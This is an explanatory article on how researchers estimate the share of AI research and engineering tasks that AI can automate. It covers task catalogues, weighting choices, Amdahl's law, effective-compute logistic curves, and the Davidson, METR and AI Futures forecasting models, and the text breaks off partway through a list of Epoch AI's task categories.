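# Estimating the share of research and engineering tasks that AI can automate

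## What "share of tasks automated" means

The share of tasks automated is the fraction of a defined body of work that AI systems do, or could do, in place of people. Modellers write it as f, a number between 0 and 1. In studies of AI's effect on its own development, the body of work is AI research and development (AI R&D). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems.

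People estimate the share of tasks automated mainly to forecast how fast AI research will go. If AI does a growing part of the work that produces better AI, progress may accelerate, leaving companies and governments less time to react to each new capability. Toner and colleagues add that fewer people would then follow the research closely enough to oversee it. Participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is.

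A figure such as "40% of AI research is automated" has no definite meaning until someone states which tasks it covers, how much weight each task gets, and what AI must do for a task to count as automated.

### Tasks and the O\*NET catalogue

The usual definition of a task, from the labour economist David Autor, is "a unit of work activity that produces output". A literature review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, repeats his examples, which include moving an object and performing a calculation. A job is a bundle of such tasks. Economists find the task a better unit than the job for studying automation because technology has greatly changed the work of secretaries and software engineers, for example, yet both occupations still exist.

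Older models sorted workers into high-skilled and low-skilled and treated technology as raising the output of a whole group. One consequence, according to *Tasks at Work* (2026), was that in the standard models a technology that made skilled workers more productive always raised the real wages of unskilled workers too. Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) started instead from what computers do. It argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more productive at open-ended problem-solving and complex communication, and compared this prediction with data on the content of American jobs from 1960 onwards.

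Estimates can differ greatly depending on whether a study assesses whole occupations or individual tasks. As Epoch AI recounts, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers in 2013 whether 70 occupations could be automated, extrapolated to the rest, and put roughly half of US employment at high risk. Arntz and colleagues redid the analysis by task in 2016 and got 9% across the OECD countries. The two figures cover different countries, but Epoch AI's review also found lower estimates in most of the studies that moved from occupations to tasks.

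The standard source for this research is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network. The US Department of Labor launched it in 1998 to replace its Dictionary of Occupational Titles, according to *A database for a changing economy*. Most of its scores come from surveys of workers, and *The O\*NET content model* finds the sampling impressive but the wording of many items vague. O\*NET lists tasks in its *Task Statements* file, which has 18,838 entries in release 31.0, each linked to exactly one occupation. It classes a task as "core" if its relevance score is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise. According to *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), economists have used such data to estimate how many jobs could be moved offshore, done remotely or automated.

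The O\*NET catalogue is too coarse for AI research. Its nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that this describes almost everything an AI engineer does, and proposes a list of more than sixty narrower tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5.

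### Four choices inside a stated share

The share of tasks automated is measured against a list of tasks, so the list has to be chosen first. Toner and colleagues separate the work of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results, dividing up computing power) from that of research engineers (writing experiment code, watching runs for crashes, fixing bugs, building datasets). At the time of their July 2025 workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering tasks such as coding, so a list of only engineering tasks would have given a higher share than a list covering both roles. Most lists leave out raising money, hiring people and running hardware, which a laboratory also has to do.

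A list of tasks may not cover all the work in a job. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of how language models might affect American jobs, concede that it is unclear whether an occupation can be broken down entirely into tasks. A list can miss tacit work needed to do the job competently, and it can treat two tasks as separate when one has to wait for the other. Lists also go out of date. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that as AI does more of the research, people may shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. If the list was written before that shift, the share automated could approach 100% while researchers still worked full time on tasks that aren't on it.

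Weights decide how much each task counts. The simplest rule counts every task once. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and they admit that ignoring finer differences in importance produces oddities, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, weight by time instead. They turn O\*NET survey answers about how often workers perform each task into approximate shares of working time, multiply each task's score by its share and add up:

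share = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w is a task's weight, a is its automation score between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. Nearly every share calculated from a task list has this form. The weights could also be costs, or the value of each task to the final result. Value is probably the most relevant weight for research and the hardest to obtain, since nobody can easily say how much the hour a team spends deciding which large training run to launch is worth.

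The share also depends on the threshold for counting a task as automated, which may be that AI helps with the task, does most of it or does all of it. According to Epoch AI's review, much of the literature fails to distinguish between full automation, higher productivity for a worker who stays on the task, and "deskilling", where the task comes to require less skill. Eloundou and colleagues call a task "exposed" if AI can halve the time it takes at equal quality, though a person may still do half the work.

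By their ratings, language models alone could speed up about 15% of US tasks to that degree. Counting software that developers might build on top of the same models raises the figure to 47% to 56%. Mouchel and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by using the 2023 ratings to count the US workers in occupations with an exposure above one half, while varying the credit given to tasks that need further software or image-handling. The count rises from 5.5 million with no credit to 74.1 million with full credit. They regard the credit as a normative choice that no data can settle.

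Finally, a share may describe what AI could do or what people use it for. Exposure ratings concern capability, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that the most cited ones describe a 2023 model applied to an American list of separate tasks. Mouchel and colleagues instead measured use. Of the tasks they could match to data on Anthropic's Claude models, only 7.6% showed measurable use after they filtered out rarely seen tasks and those the 2023 ratings had marked as unexposed. This is a lower bound, since people also use other companies' systems. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of software agents set up on the code-hosting site GitHub, finds that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing so.

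People use AI on some tasks that capability measures class as unexposed. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, 304 have no exposure according to one of Mouchel and colleagues' indices. Most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation, but the slow part is other work, so people use AI on them without coming close to halving the time they take.

### A worked example and Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher has five tasks in a 40-hour week, and AI takes over three of them completely.

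| Task | Hours per week | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting results | 2 | AI |
| Finding out why a run crashed | 4 | AI |
| Writing experiment code | 6 | AI |
| Designing experiments | 10 | Researcher |
| Interpreting results and choosing what to do next | 18 | Researcher |

AI has automated three of the five tasks, or 60% by count, and 12 of the 40 hours, or 30% by time. If the researcher's employer values an hour on either of the last two tasks three times as much as an hour on the others, the share by value is 12/96, or 12.5%. Splitting the 18-hour task into three smaller ones lowers the share by count to 3/7, or about 43%, but does not change the other two shares.

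How much faster does the work go? Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the answer. Let the whole job take T hours, and let a fraction f of that time go to tasks that AI now performs s times as fast. The untouched part still takes (1 − f)T hours and the accelerated part takes fT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does its part in practically no time, f/s is close to zero and the speed-up is about 1/(1 − f). For the researcher this is 1/0.7, or 1.43, so a 40-hour job takes 28 hours. If AI only halves the time of the three tasks, the job takes 34 hours and the speed-up is 1.18. If AI does them in practically no time but the researcher spends five hours checking its output, the job takes 33 hours and the speed-up is 1.21.

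In this formula, f must be the share of working time that the automated tasks took up before they were automated. Using the share of tasks by count, 60%, would give a speed-up of 2.5, which is too high for this researcher. Using a time diary kept after the automation would understate the speed-up. The researcher still works 40 hours but spends them all on the two remaining tasks, so the diary would show no hours on the tasks that AI does.

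The law also explains why small differences between high shares matter so much. A share of 50% gives a 2-fold speed-up, 90% gives 10-fold and 99% gives 100-fold. Estimates of 95% and 98% are only three percentage points apart, but they imply speed-ups of 20-fold and 50-fold.

### Serial and parallel uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a worker's output. If the five tasks are successive steps of one project, saving 12 hours lets the researcher finish the project in 28 hours, 1.43 times as fast. This is serial uplift. If the researcher instead spends the saved hours on other projects, the laboratory in effect has 1.43 researchers rather than one, which is parallel uplift.

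Adding researchers usually raises output less than speeding up the existing ones by the same factor, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones and large teams duplicate effort. Modellers represent this by making output grow with L^α, where L is the amount of labour and α is below 1. With α at 0.3, having 1.43 times as many researchers raises output by only about 11%. If everything, including experiments, went 1.43 times as fast, output would rise by 43%.

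METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats 1/(1 − f) as parallel uplift, where f is the share of tasks automated. In its model, people work only on the tasks that AI has not taken over, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times the labour it had before. The share can also be calculated from the uplift, u, as f = 1 − 1/u. An uplift of 1.33 corresponds to a share of 25%, and an uplift of 2 to 50%. If the model's assumptions hold, researchers' survey answers about how much more they get done can therefore be used to estimate the share.

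### Effective compute and the logistic curve

Some estimates derive the share from a measure of how capable AI is, and the usual measure is effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Better algorithms get the same result from less of it, so effective compute multiplies the two:

E = C × S

Effective compute is C × S, where C is training compute and S is the gain from better algorithms since some starting date. A company that doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Toner and colleagues report that some companies track S by measuring how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss, which is the model's error on its training data.

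Effective compute can grow without limit, while a share has to stay between 0 and 1. The logistic function maps the one to the other. It is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = v × (ln E − ln H)

H is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the work, and v sets how steeply the share rises. The quantity x is the logit of the share f, which is ln(f/(1 − f)). A share of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of 1, 90% about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. The S-curve becomes a straight line when the share is plotted on a logit scale against the logarithm of effective compute, which makes it much easier to fit and extend.

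METR gives two reasons for using this curve. It is the simplest function that turns any number into a fraction, and near the top, each further step in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work, which is plausible. Neither reason is evidence that research tasks actually become automatable in this pattern. Under this curve, the speed-up from Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − f), equals 1 + e^x, where x is the logit of the automated share f. Once the share is high, each additional unit of x multiplies the speed-up by nearly 2.7.

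### Elasticity of substitution

Research needs several inputs, and it matters how well plenty of one makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common way to build it into a model is the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). For labour L and compute K it reads:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

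Y is output and a is the weight on compute. When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, Y = K^a × L^(1−a). When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2011) uses the same kind of function, written in terms of σ, for high-skilled and low-skilled workers who can only partly replace each other.

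With equal weights and one unit each of compute and labour to start, multiplying compute by 100 while holding labour fixed raises output tenfold under Cobb-Douglas, and more compute would raise it further. With ρ at −2, the same change raises output by 41%, and any further increase in compute barely affects it.

The inputs can also be tasks, and Amdahl's law is then the extreme case in which no task can replace another. Under this assumption, the researcher in the example cannot make up for poor experimental design with more plots. The assumption is cautious, because faster coding may let a team run many rough experiments instead of a few careful ones, and the true gain would then exceed 1/(1 − f). METR assumes no substitution between tasks, which it calls conservative, but uses a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and compute.

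### Top-down and bottom-up estimates

A top-down estimate calculates the share from a formula with a few parameters. METR's note is a typical example. Its model has eight parameters, and once they have values, it can calculate the share for any past or future year from that year's level of effective compute. A bottom-up estimate starts from individual tasks. Someone judges or measures what AI does on each task, weights the results and adds them up, as in the weighted sum above.

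The four choices are easier to see in a bottom-up estimate, where readers can inspect the list, weights and ratings, than in a top-down model, which builds the choices into its parameters. METR's model puts the share in January 2026 at between 25% and 50%, a range based not on a list of tasks but on what its author describes as an educated guess from other models and from asking around. The use of 1/(1 − f) implies that tasks are weighted by hours of labour, and the threshold is strict, since a task counts only if people no longer spend time on it. A bottom-up figure that counts tasks equally, or that includes tasks on which AI merely helps, therefore measures something different from METR's f, even if both are 40%.

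## Top-down models that tie the share to computing power

Modellers who take a top-down approach to AI research choose the shape of a curve that links the share of tasks automated to effective compute. They set the curve's position with one or two guesses about what AI can do at particular levels of effective compute, then project effective compute into the future. Nobody has yet observed AI doing 99% of research, so the upper part of the curve depends entirely on the chosen shape.

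### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). He counts tasks across the whole economy and weights them by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could produce a figure of 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

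Davidson calls the distance from 20% to 100% the effective FLOP gap. It is the factor by which effective compute has to grow between training AI that can do 20% of the tasks and training AI that can do all of them. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure compute. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, and he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. In his central case, AI reaches 20% at 10³² FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶, measured at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms.

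The 10,000-fold figure excludes the increase in computing power needed to get from the AI of 2023 to AI that can do 20% of economic tasks. It is also an estimate for the whole economy, not for AI research in particular. Davidson assumed that software and hardware research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI that can do 20% of economic tasks might already have automated, for example, 40% of the tasks in that research.

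He reached his best guess by weighing several rough arguments:

| Argument | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Limits of existing systems, combined with the estimated compute needed for AGI | Below about 10⁹ |
| How AI's abilities have grown with training compute | About 10⁵ |
| How the abilities of people and animals vary with brain size | About 10² |
| Practical difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
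| Possible need to train on tasks that last months rather than seconds | Above 10⁵ |

The estimate of 10⁵ comes from OpenAI's early language models. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size, or about 10⁵ in total (300 × 300 is 90,000), might be enough to cross the gap. For the brain-size estimate, he used data suggesting that a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. A tenfold bigger brain would then add about 120 points, which he thought enough to cross the gap, and a tenfold bigger AI model might need 100 times the training compute. He calls this extrapolation heroic. It also treats ability as a single quantity. AI may be far better at some tasks than at others, and so may automate many tasks long before it can do the rest.

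Davidson converts the gap into years by dividing it by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to cross without AI helping researchers. His simulations suggest that help from AI shortens this time by a factor of about 2.5.

The simulations also need values between 20% and 100%. In the central case, the model's code sets the share to 50% at about 5 × 10³³ FLOP. Effective compute must therefore grow 52-fold to raise the share from 20% to 50%, and another 193-fold to reach 100%. Below 20%, the share falls to exactly zero at 10³⁰ FLOP.

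A critic who read the code found that this spacing makes every point on the curve depend on the size of the gap. If a user makes the last tasks harder while keeping the 20% point fixed, the easiest tasks become even easier. Raising the requirement for full automation a thousandfold in this way makes the 6% point arrive about two and a half years earlier. Davidson assumed that investment in AI accelerates once AI can do 6% of tasks, so assuming that the hardest tasks are harder has the odd effect of starting the simulated investment boom sooner.

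The position of the curve depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions about current AI. A later reworking of the model assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI R&D tasks and had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train. It kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation requires about a million times more effective FLOP. Full automation then required about 2 × 10³² FLOP, some 5,000 times less than Davidson's central figure.

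### METR's two equations

METR (2026) applied the same approach to AI research alone. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note in about 15 hours, wanted a model that readers could understand more easily than earlier ones, and he chose several assumptions that make automation slower. The model has one equation for algorithmic progress:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

The other equation is the logistic curve already described, with effective compute written as C × S:

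f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = v × (ln(C × S) − ln H)

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Gain from better algorithms (S′ is its increase per unit of time) | Growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; annual growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| L | Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
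| f | Share of tasks automated | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| H | Effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| v | Steepness of the curve | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| α | Returns to labour | α/(α + ζ) between 0.12 and 0.35 |
| ζ | Returns to compute | α + ζ between 0.8 and 1 |
| β | How quickly further algorithmic progress gets harder | 0.3 to 1 |

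In the equation for algorithmic progress, L/(1 − f) is the amount of human labour on each task that AI has not automated. The equation leaves out AI's labour because METR assumes that AI works so much faster than people that automated tasks never delay the rest of the work. The model also assumes that AI does every task it can do, so it allows no time for laboratories to set up tools or learn to trust the output.

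Dividing the equation by S gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

S′/S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

The last factor represents the idea, familiar from the economist Charles Jones's growth models, that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. If β is 1, research input has to double each time S doubles to keep progress at the same percentage rate. If β is 0.3, it has to rise by only 23%.

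The exponent α greatly reduces the effect of automation on research. At a share of 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times the human labour it would get without AI. The ranges in the table put α between about 0.10 and 0.35, so this extra labour multiplies research output by between 1.6 and 5. According to METR, growth in compute therefore adds more to research output than growth in labour.

Like the range for f, the other values are educated guesses. Kwa's colleague David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which means slower automation. Each simulation draws its parameters at random from triangular distributions, in which the probability peaks at one value and falls linearly to zero at both ends of the range, so values outside the ranges never occur.

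The model treats the growth of compute as given. A company whose AI does more research might earn more and buy more chips, but METR's equations leave this out. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, includes such effects, along with the costs of expanding computing capacity quickly.

### What the logistic curve implies about the last tasks

The curve can be read as a distribution of tasks by difficulty. Suppose every research task has a level of effective compute at which AI becomes able to do it. Then f is the fraction of tasks whose level AI has passed, and H is the level of the median task. With 1/v at 2.5, the middle half of tasks have levels within a factor of about 16 of H.

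The curve takes a simpler form in terms of odds, which are the automated share divided by the unautomated share:

f/(1 − f) = (E/H)^v

Here E is effective compute, C × S. Rearranging gives the part of the work that AI cannot yet do:

1 − f = 1 / (1 + (E/H)^v)

Once E is much larger than H, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the unautomated share is approximately (H/E)^v. Under this power law, multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor always divides the unautomated share by a fixed factor, so the share never reaches zero. With 1/v at 2.5, halving the share takes about 5.7 times as much effective compute, whether it starts at 10% or 0.1%.

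How long it takes to automate the last tasks depends heavily on 1/v. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% takes a 36-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, a 400-fold increase if it is 2.5, and a 24,000-fold increase if it is 4.2. At METR's starting rate of growth, with algorithms improving 5-fold and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, effective compute rises 13-fold a year. The three increases would then take 1.4, 2.3 and 3.9 years.

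For a longer example, take f in January 2026 to be 37.5%, the middle of METR's range, and ask when it reaches 99%:

1. The logit of 37.5% is ln(0.375/0.625), or −0.51. The logit of 99% is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. The difference is 5.1 logits.
2. With 1/v at 2.5, each logit takes an increase of 2.5 in the natural logarithm of effective compute. The whole distance is about 12.8, and e^12.8 is roughly 350,000.
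3. At 13-fold a year, the logarithm rises by 2.57 a year. A 350,000-fold increase therefore takes about five years, which gives a date around the start of 2031.

METR's median date for 99% is more than a year later, in 2032, mainly because effective compute does not keep growing 13-fold a year in the model. Algorithmic progress slows first. The proportional change in the growth rate of S is:

α × (growth of L/(1 − f)) + ζ × (growth of C) − β × (growth of S)

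With every parameter in the middle of its range, and growth measured in natural logarithms, this comes to 0.22 + 0.66 − 1.05, or −0.17. The growth rate of S therefore initially falls by about 17% a year, even though labour and compute are growing quickly. After 2029, the assumed growth of labour and compute also drops. If effective compute grew only sevenfold a year, each logit would take about 1.3 years rather than one. The middle of the range for 1/v is also 2.85 rather than 2.5, which adds another eight months even at 13-fold growth.

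This curve differs from Davidson's mainly in its power-law tail. A logistic curve through his central points for 20% and 50% has a 1/v of about 2.85, well inside METR's range. At 10³⁶ FLOP, where Davidson's curve reaches 100%, that logistic curve is at about 86%. The two models can therefore be close for the first half of the work and still imply very different amounts of compute for the rest.

### The AI Futures Model and the last few per cent

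METR's note simplifies the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 33-parameter model from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Only part of that model concerns the share automated, and that share covers coding rather than all of AI research. A separate part, which METR says needs about six more parameters, represents research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run. METR uses one curve for all research and engineering tasks, so its f of 99% covers more of a laboratory's work than 99% would in the AI Futures Model.

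The share of coding tasks in the AI Futures Model also follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, but one that levels off above 100%, at 105% by default:

f = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−x)), up to a maximum of 1

A share above 100% has no meaning, so the curve stops at 100%, which it reaches when x is ln 20, or about 3.0. An ordinary logistic curve is only at 95% there and never reaches 100%. With the modified curve, a finite level of effective compute is enough to automate all coding. The developers chose this because they find it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding tasks. METR regards the 105% ceiling as somewhat arbitrary.

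The compute needed for full automation depends heavily on the exact ceiling. With a ceiling of 101% instead of 105%, the curve would reach 100% at an x of 4.6 instead of 3.0. If 1/v were 2.5, that would take 56 times as much effective compute. No current measurement could distinguish the two ceilings, since their curves differ by only about two percentage points when half of the work is automated.

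The AI Futures Model also lets tasks substitute for one another to a small degree, while METR's does not. The effect of this choice follows from the CES function. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour on the automated tasks and people share out their labour L over the rest. When ρ is negative, the automated tasks drop out of the sum, which leaves (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the total effective labour:

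L / (1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

METR's assumption of no substitution corresponds to a ρ of minus infinity. The exponent is then 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Model sets ρ at −2 by default, which makes the exponent 1.5. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, which makes it 3. At a share of 90%, effective labour could thus rise 10-fold under METR's assumption, up to 32-fold under the AI Futures Project's and up to 1,000-fold under Davidson's. The table combines the effects of the ceiling and of substitution:

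| x | Share on an ordinary logistic curve | Labour multiplier with no substitution | Share with a ceiling of 105% | Highest labour multiplier with ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 52.5% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 | 77% | 9 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4 | 92% | 49 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 13 | 97% | 196 |
| 3 | 95% | 21 | 100% | No limit from human labour |

At an x of 2.5, the shares differ by five percentage points, but the multipliers differ by a factor of about 15. The multipliers for ρ = −2 are upper limits because the AI Futures Model limits AI's speed on the tasks it takes over. In the model, AI works only somewhat faster than a person when it first becomes able to do a coding task, and it speeds up as effective compute grows, so newly automated tasks can still slow the whole project down.

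Once AI can do all the coding, coding labour depends only on how many copies the company can run. With a Cobb-Douglas function, research output would grow without limit as labour grew, even if compute for experiments stayed fixed. The AI Futures Project considers this implausible and makes labour and compute slight complements, with a ρ of about −0.15. If the two inputs had equal weights, unlimited labour could raise output at most about 100-fold. METR keeps Cobb-Douglas, which makes automation arrive sooner. Kwa argues that the choice of function makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the relevant years. A developer of the AI Futures Model replied that the choice does matter in their model, because it allows full automation of coding, but accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation in METR's.

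The two models also differ in how they set the curve's position. METR guesses the current share and the steepness directly. The AI Futures Model originally worked back from an end point called the Automated Coder. This is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's developers estimated the effective compute this would take by extrapolating AI's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. They set the required horizon at more than a century of human work.

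METR objects that this makes the model far too sensitive to a poorly defined quantity. One parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it alone can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In 2026 the developers added other ways of setting the curve, including one that uses present uplift and how fast "uplift minus one" is doubling. In METR's model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so uplift minus one is f/(1 − f), the odds from the logistic curve. As long as effective compute grows at a constant rate, these odds grow exponentially. With 1/v at 2.5 and 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, they double about every eight months.

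### Testing the shape of the curve

Kwa's intuition about the top of the curve is that each step in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains. A commenter on METR's note observed that this is nearly the same as saying that AI's failure rate falls as a power law, and thought that data on time horizons support this. Those data fit fairly well with a model in which AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If that likelihood falls as a power of effective compute, so does the failure rate on short tasks.

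This gives some support to a smooth tail, but it concerns how often AI fails at tasks of a given kind. The share automated depends on how many kinds of task there are and how much harder some are than others. Test results on self-contained programming problems give little information about whether choosing a research direction lies on the same curve.

Other curves fit what people believe about the present equally well, because near a share of 40% they are all within a few percentage points of the logistic curve and of one another. Suppose the difficulty of tasks, measured by the logarithm of the effective compute they need, followed a normal distribution with the same centre and spread as the logistic one. With 1/v at 2.5, AI would reach 99% with about 2.6 times less effective compute than under the logistic distribution, and 99.9% with about 26 times less, because a normal distribution has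 fewer extremely hard tasks. Alternatively, 2% of the work might need something that more effective compute can never provide, such as a legally required human signature. The curve would then level off at 98%, and under Amdahl's law the speed-up could not exceed 50-fold.

METR's sensitivity analysis fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others at random as before, and recorded the median year in which AI reaches 99%. It did not vary the shape. The steepness v and the difficulty exponent β had the largest effects. The median moves to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, meaning that going from 50% to 73% takes a 37-fold increase in effective compute. A β of 0.9 gives a median of 2034. The split between labour and compute has little effect, since both inputs grow quickly. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β, unless something halts progress or people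 deliberately slow it. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought METR's model gave an implausibly high probability of AI reaching 99% before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than its output.

Another commenter replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function, so that a shortage of labour or compute could hold research back. The change delayed automation in the model by perhaps only two years, although the commenter, like economists generally, had expected such bottlenecks to be decisive.

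The same commenter then set β so high that algorithms stopped improving, and the model still reached 99% by 2045. On METR's assumed path, compute alone grows roughly 300,000-fold between 2026 and 2045, close to the 350,000-fold increase in the worked example. The logistic curve and the assumed growth of compute are therefore enough to bring the model to 99%, though the equation for algorithmic progress affects the date. Kwa agreed that the shape of the curve is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

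All of these models also leave out data. Davidson lists this among the limitations of his framework, which includes software and compute but not training data or the simulated environments in which AI practises tasks. A commenter on METR's note raised the same objection. Experiments produce some data, for instance on which algorithms work better, but judging the results usually requires real tasks or good imitations, which someone has to collect from the world. One of the AI Futures Model's developers says their model implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and guesses that modelling data explicitly would lengthen the forecasts a little.

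The effect on the curve depends on which tasks lack data. Programming has plenty of examples and automatic checks, but decisions about which large training run to launch are rare and take months to judge. If most of the tasks that remain when the share reaches 90% are like those decisions, the curve would flatten near the top, and a value of v estimated from the automation of coding would be too high for the rest of the work.

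All three models also have the problem of treating capability as a single number. The AI Futures Model's developers now say it is increasingly fraught to assume that one quantity of training compute determines capability, and their website instead shows an index of benchmark scores by default. But in their model, this index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so the automation curve keeps its shape.

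METR wanted to test its model on earlier years, but Kwa thought this probably impossible because AI automated very little research before 2025. So the model's only test against the past is a rough check of its slope against guesses for 2025. The note suggests several ways to estimate v in future: repeating uplift studies over time, comparing older and newer AI models on the same work, estimating how long the tasks in AI research take people, and counting the tasks AI takes over each year.

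## Bottom-up estimates from lists of research tasks

A bottom-up estimate replaces the curve with many small judgements, added up in the weighted sum given earlier. If raters score the tasks on a scale, the estimator also has to choose the rating from which a task counts as automated. The share is then the total weight of the tasks that reach this threshold:

S(t) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where a = 1 if r ≥ t, and a = 0 otherwise

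Here w is a task's weight, r is its rating and t is the threshold.

An estimator can also skip the threshold and average the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, the weighted average equals S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + S(4) + S(5), because a task with a rating of 3 counts towards S(1), S(2) and S(3). The average does not show how the ratings are spread. If AI does half of the tasks alone (5) and barely helps with the other half (1), the average is 3, the same as if every task had a rating of 3.

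This method needs no measure of effective compute and no assumption about how hard the last tasks are. But the result holds only for the date of the ratings, and people can dispute every entry, weight and rating.

### Epoch AI's interviews with researchers

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and about which parts of it AI might take over. Their answers covered six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen divided the first four areas into eight kinds of work and summarised how easily AI could automate each:

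| Area | Kind of work | Examples | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Research direction, ideas for improving a system | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Experiment plans, priorities | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Writing code, creating a dataset | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Saving memory or compute, preparing a system for large-scale use | Unclear |
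| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Allocating compute, investigating network faults | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, noticing hardware problems | Easier |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Judging whether results confirm a hypothesis | Harder |

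If the eight kinds of work have equal weight, AI could automate three of them (37.5%) counting only the "easier" ones, or six (75%) counting the "unclear" ones too.

The participants disagreed about the pace. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Judging by how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The remaining four expected better assistants but little full automation. All eight expected automation over those five years to be concentrated in implementation, such as coding and debugging.

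One participant warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than an estimate based on working hours. One reason, which Owen found in the interviews, is that high-level planning takes relatively little of researchers' time but largely determines whether a project succeeds.

### The task list and the rating scale

Epoch AI compiled its list of June 2026 from published literature and brainstorming. Like Owen's summary of the interviews, it has six categories, which its authors say earlier work inspired. They follow the research cycle at a company that develops the most capable models, and each has its own inputs and outputs. The "Run" category, for example, might start with a benchmark and the software needed to run it, and end with a set of results. It has three subcategories:

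- monitoring runs, which means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting a run back on course;
- operating hardware, which means keeping large clusters of chips healthy and busy, and recovering quickly from faults;
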